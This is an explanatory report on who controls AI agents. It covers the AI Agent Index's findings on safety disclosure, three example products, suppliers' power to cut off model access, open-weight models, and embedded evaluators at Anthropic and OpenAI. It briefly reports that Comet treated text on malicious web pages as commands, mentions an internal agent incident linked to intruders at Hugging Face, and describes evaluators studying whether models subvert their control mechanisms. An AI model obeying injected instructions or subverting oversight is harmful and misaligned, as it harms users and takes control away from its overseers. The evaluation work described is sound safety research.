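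| User (the employee) | Wording the request, refusing a payment | The browser window | Pressing a stop button, if there is one | Following the firm's rules |
| Travel website | Requiring a login or a check for humans | The clicks and the order | Blocking the visitor or cancelling the order | Its own part of the sale |

If the agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong week, each party has seen only part of the mistake. The model developer's servers processed the text in which the model misread the date, but nobody at the company knew when the fair was. The browser company has a log but will probably read it only after a complaint. The website received what looked like an ordinary order. The employee knew the right date, but the agent may have paid before she looked back at the screen.

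Some ways of stopping the agent are also more precise than others. The employee can stop one booking, but the model developer might have to cut off all the browser company's customers, which it would be unlikely to do over one hotel room. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company clearly bears responsibility in such a chain. A court could still decide who pays for the room, but the firm would not learn from the decision which layer to fix.

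### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index provides the most detailed evidence on how real products divide control. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business agents. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its emergency stops, and a second person checked every entry. They used only information public by 31 December 2025 and ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied and only four sent substantive comments.

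The researchers found no public information for 17% of the 1,350 fields. Among the 240 safety fields, they found none for 135 (56%). The share of safety fields without public information was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

| Part of control | Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Developer refers to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Limits | No documented guardrails | 9 |
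| Seeing | No usage monitoring, or only notices about rate limits | 12 |
| Seeing | No documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Seeing | Stable identifiers that a website can check | 7 |
| Stopping | Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Answering for it | System card about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Answering for it | No information about outside testing | 23 |

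A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since a developer may have one without describing it. But customers choosing between products can't rely on a safeguard they have no way to learn about. Even a documented way to stop agents may be crude, because some business platforms can't stop one of a customer's agents without stopping them all.

The four agent-specific system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that own the models. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. An agent's risks often arise from faults in its tools, memory or permissions, which a test of the model alone can miss.

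American companies make 21 of the 30 agents and Chinese companies make 5. The other four come from companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. Agents from outside China clearly depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Staufer and colleagues conclude that almost all the agents do, which is a little strong because they also report that Chinese developers run their own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which supply these models, also make ten of the 30 agents, so they compete with many of their customers.

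The Index counts products, not users, so it can show that many builders depend on three companies but not what share of the world's agent activity runs on those companies' models. It is also a year old and leaves out agents that do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis. An earlier edition covered 67 systems and also found little information about how developers manage risk, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Because that edition used different criteria, comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

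### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues describe three products that divide control very differently. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and runs the agent on its own virtual computer. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps. It also digitally signs each request it sends to a website, so the website can use a public key to confirm where the request came from. No other agent in the Index signed its requests this way. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can change the model, the permissions or the virtual computer without asking another company.

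Perplexity's Comet browser had the highest autonomy in the Index. Once a user submitted a request, Comet carried on without approval steps, and the user couldn't easily intervene until it had finished. It also had very little safety documentation, and the Index found no safety evaluation or outside testing of the agent. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could still treat text on a malicious web page as commands. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the appeals court's reasoning relied on the user's part in directing the agent, which fits poorly with the Index's description of Comet.

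HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets business customers create Breeze agents by filling in templates. Agents require approval by default, but one that starts automatically when a customer record changes can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use customers will find for the agents. The model always comes from OpenAI, and customers can't inspect it. HubSpot hired a firm to try to break into the system but did not publish the method or results.

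ChatGPT Agent has the best documentation, but that is not enough to show that one company should control every part of an agent, because risk also depends on what the agent can access and how easily a person can step in. Breeze works mainly inside a customer's own databases, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders, whoever controls the model. Comet's problem was less Perplexity's dependence on other companies than the agent's wide access to the web and the few points at which a person could step in.

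### What the owners of the models can do

A company that builds its agent on someone else's model depends on the model's owner for its costs, permitted uses and continued access. If the owner raises its prices, every builder that uses the model faces higher costs at once. Agents from dozens of companies could also become less safe on the day they switch to a new version of the model, if that version is easier to fool with hidden instructions.

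Owners set permitted uses through contracts and software that filters what the model does. Even governments accept such terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around its models when the American military uses them. OpenAI also supplies the models only through the cloud, so it can keep control of them after the sale.

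The clearest example of the power to cut off access involves Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that Cursor would lose OpenAI's models on 12 November and would get no new ones before then. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said 76 days was the longest notice the contract provided.

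OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. This is a substantial reason, but OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes directly with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and the effect on a builder that loses its model is the same in either case.

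OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for its models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the price.

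The reversal shows that a model supplier can also depend on an agent builder. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's conjectures that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Nobody has confirmed either motive. Cursor was also well placed to survive a cut-off, because it had other suppliers and its users could have kept using OpenAI's existing models through their own accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. A small builder with one supplier and no rich owner would have had much less bargaining power.

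### Switching models and publishing them

A builder's easiest protection is the ability to switch models. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index, mostly business platforms, explicitly let users choose among model providers. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so a builder doesn't always have to rebuild those connections for a new model. The builder must still retest the agent, because the new model may mishandle instructions that the old one followed. A builder that moves from GPT to Claude also still depends on one of the same three owners.

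Open-weight models give users more independence. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy, and the developer can't stop them by raising the price or closing their account. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, which is enough for a lot of business work.

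The same independence makes open-weight models impossible to recall. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can repair or withdraw it for everybody. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the old copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. If a company limits a closed model with strong hacking abilities to trusted customers, and the four-month lag holds for those abilities too, other people could download a comparable model four months later. The restriction would then give defenders only those four months to repair their systems.

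Developers of open-weight models can still depend on large companies for computing power. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes an agreement in which Reflection, an open-model startup, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended it, people could keep using the models Reflection had already published, but Reflection might struggle to train the next one. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Clubic. Control over agents could therefore become more concentrated among data centre owners even as the choice of models grows.

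### Agents inside the laboratories

The Index covers only products the public can use. Staufer and colleagues note that the agents companies run internally, which include some of the strongest, are much more opaque. A laboratory may use a model in its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

Inside an AI laboratory, one company develops the model, builds the agent, deploys it and employs the people who use it. This makes the agent easy to stop in principle, because no contract or outside customer prevents it. But the only outsiders who might notice a problem are the owners of systems that the agent reaches. Hugging Face learned that it was one of them when it found the intruders.

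Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI's employees made the safety decisions at every step of that incident, from how to supervise an untested model to how soon to resume testing. OpenAI's nonprofit parent still controls such decisions, and OpenAI had made commitments about them to attorneys general. This formal power is useful only if the people who hold it hear about the problem in time, but OpenAI says its own incident leaders didn't know what some of its teams had seen.

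Outsiders have started to press AI companies for information about their agents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after harm has occurred. METR had started earlier, with a pilot in February to assess the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*.

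### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord let its signatories decide how much their outside auditors could see.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture doesn't meet that standard.

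The arrangement with METR is much stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can't see customer data, protected legal advice or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR was the only organisation in the top tier of three, and organisations in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

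METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving came out three weeks later. It gave the public an estimate that nobody could have made without inside access. METR was free to publish its conclusion, but Anthropic's redactions limited readers' ability to check it.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the six METR employees to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important things unread. He sells security services and may favour larger audits for that reason, but the number of agents supports his view. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 in August, or 5,000 for each METR employee. The team will have to choose what to examine and use software to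 search the rest.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme began badly. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which matters because evaluators need employees to tell them about problems that aren't in the documents.

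On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
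- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious investigations, but the assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such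 work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so they at least know that information is missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to approve the members of some teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main complaint matches a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

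According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be the most important omission. The failures before the Hugging Face attack were largely failures to follow such rules, since people saw the warnings and let the tests continue. An assessor who studied only the models could miss the same failure next time.

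Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. This is especially hard with agents, because their behaviour depends on their tools, their permissions and the other agents they interact with.

Evaluators also have no power to stop an agent. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. If METR finds that an agent is dangerous, it can tell Anthropic and, within agreed limits, the public, but only Anthropic or a government with the legal power to do so can switch the agent off.
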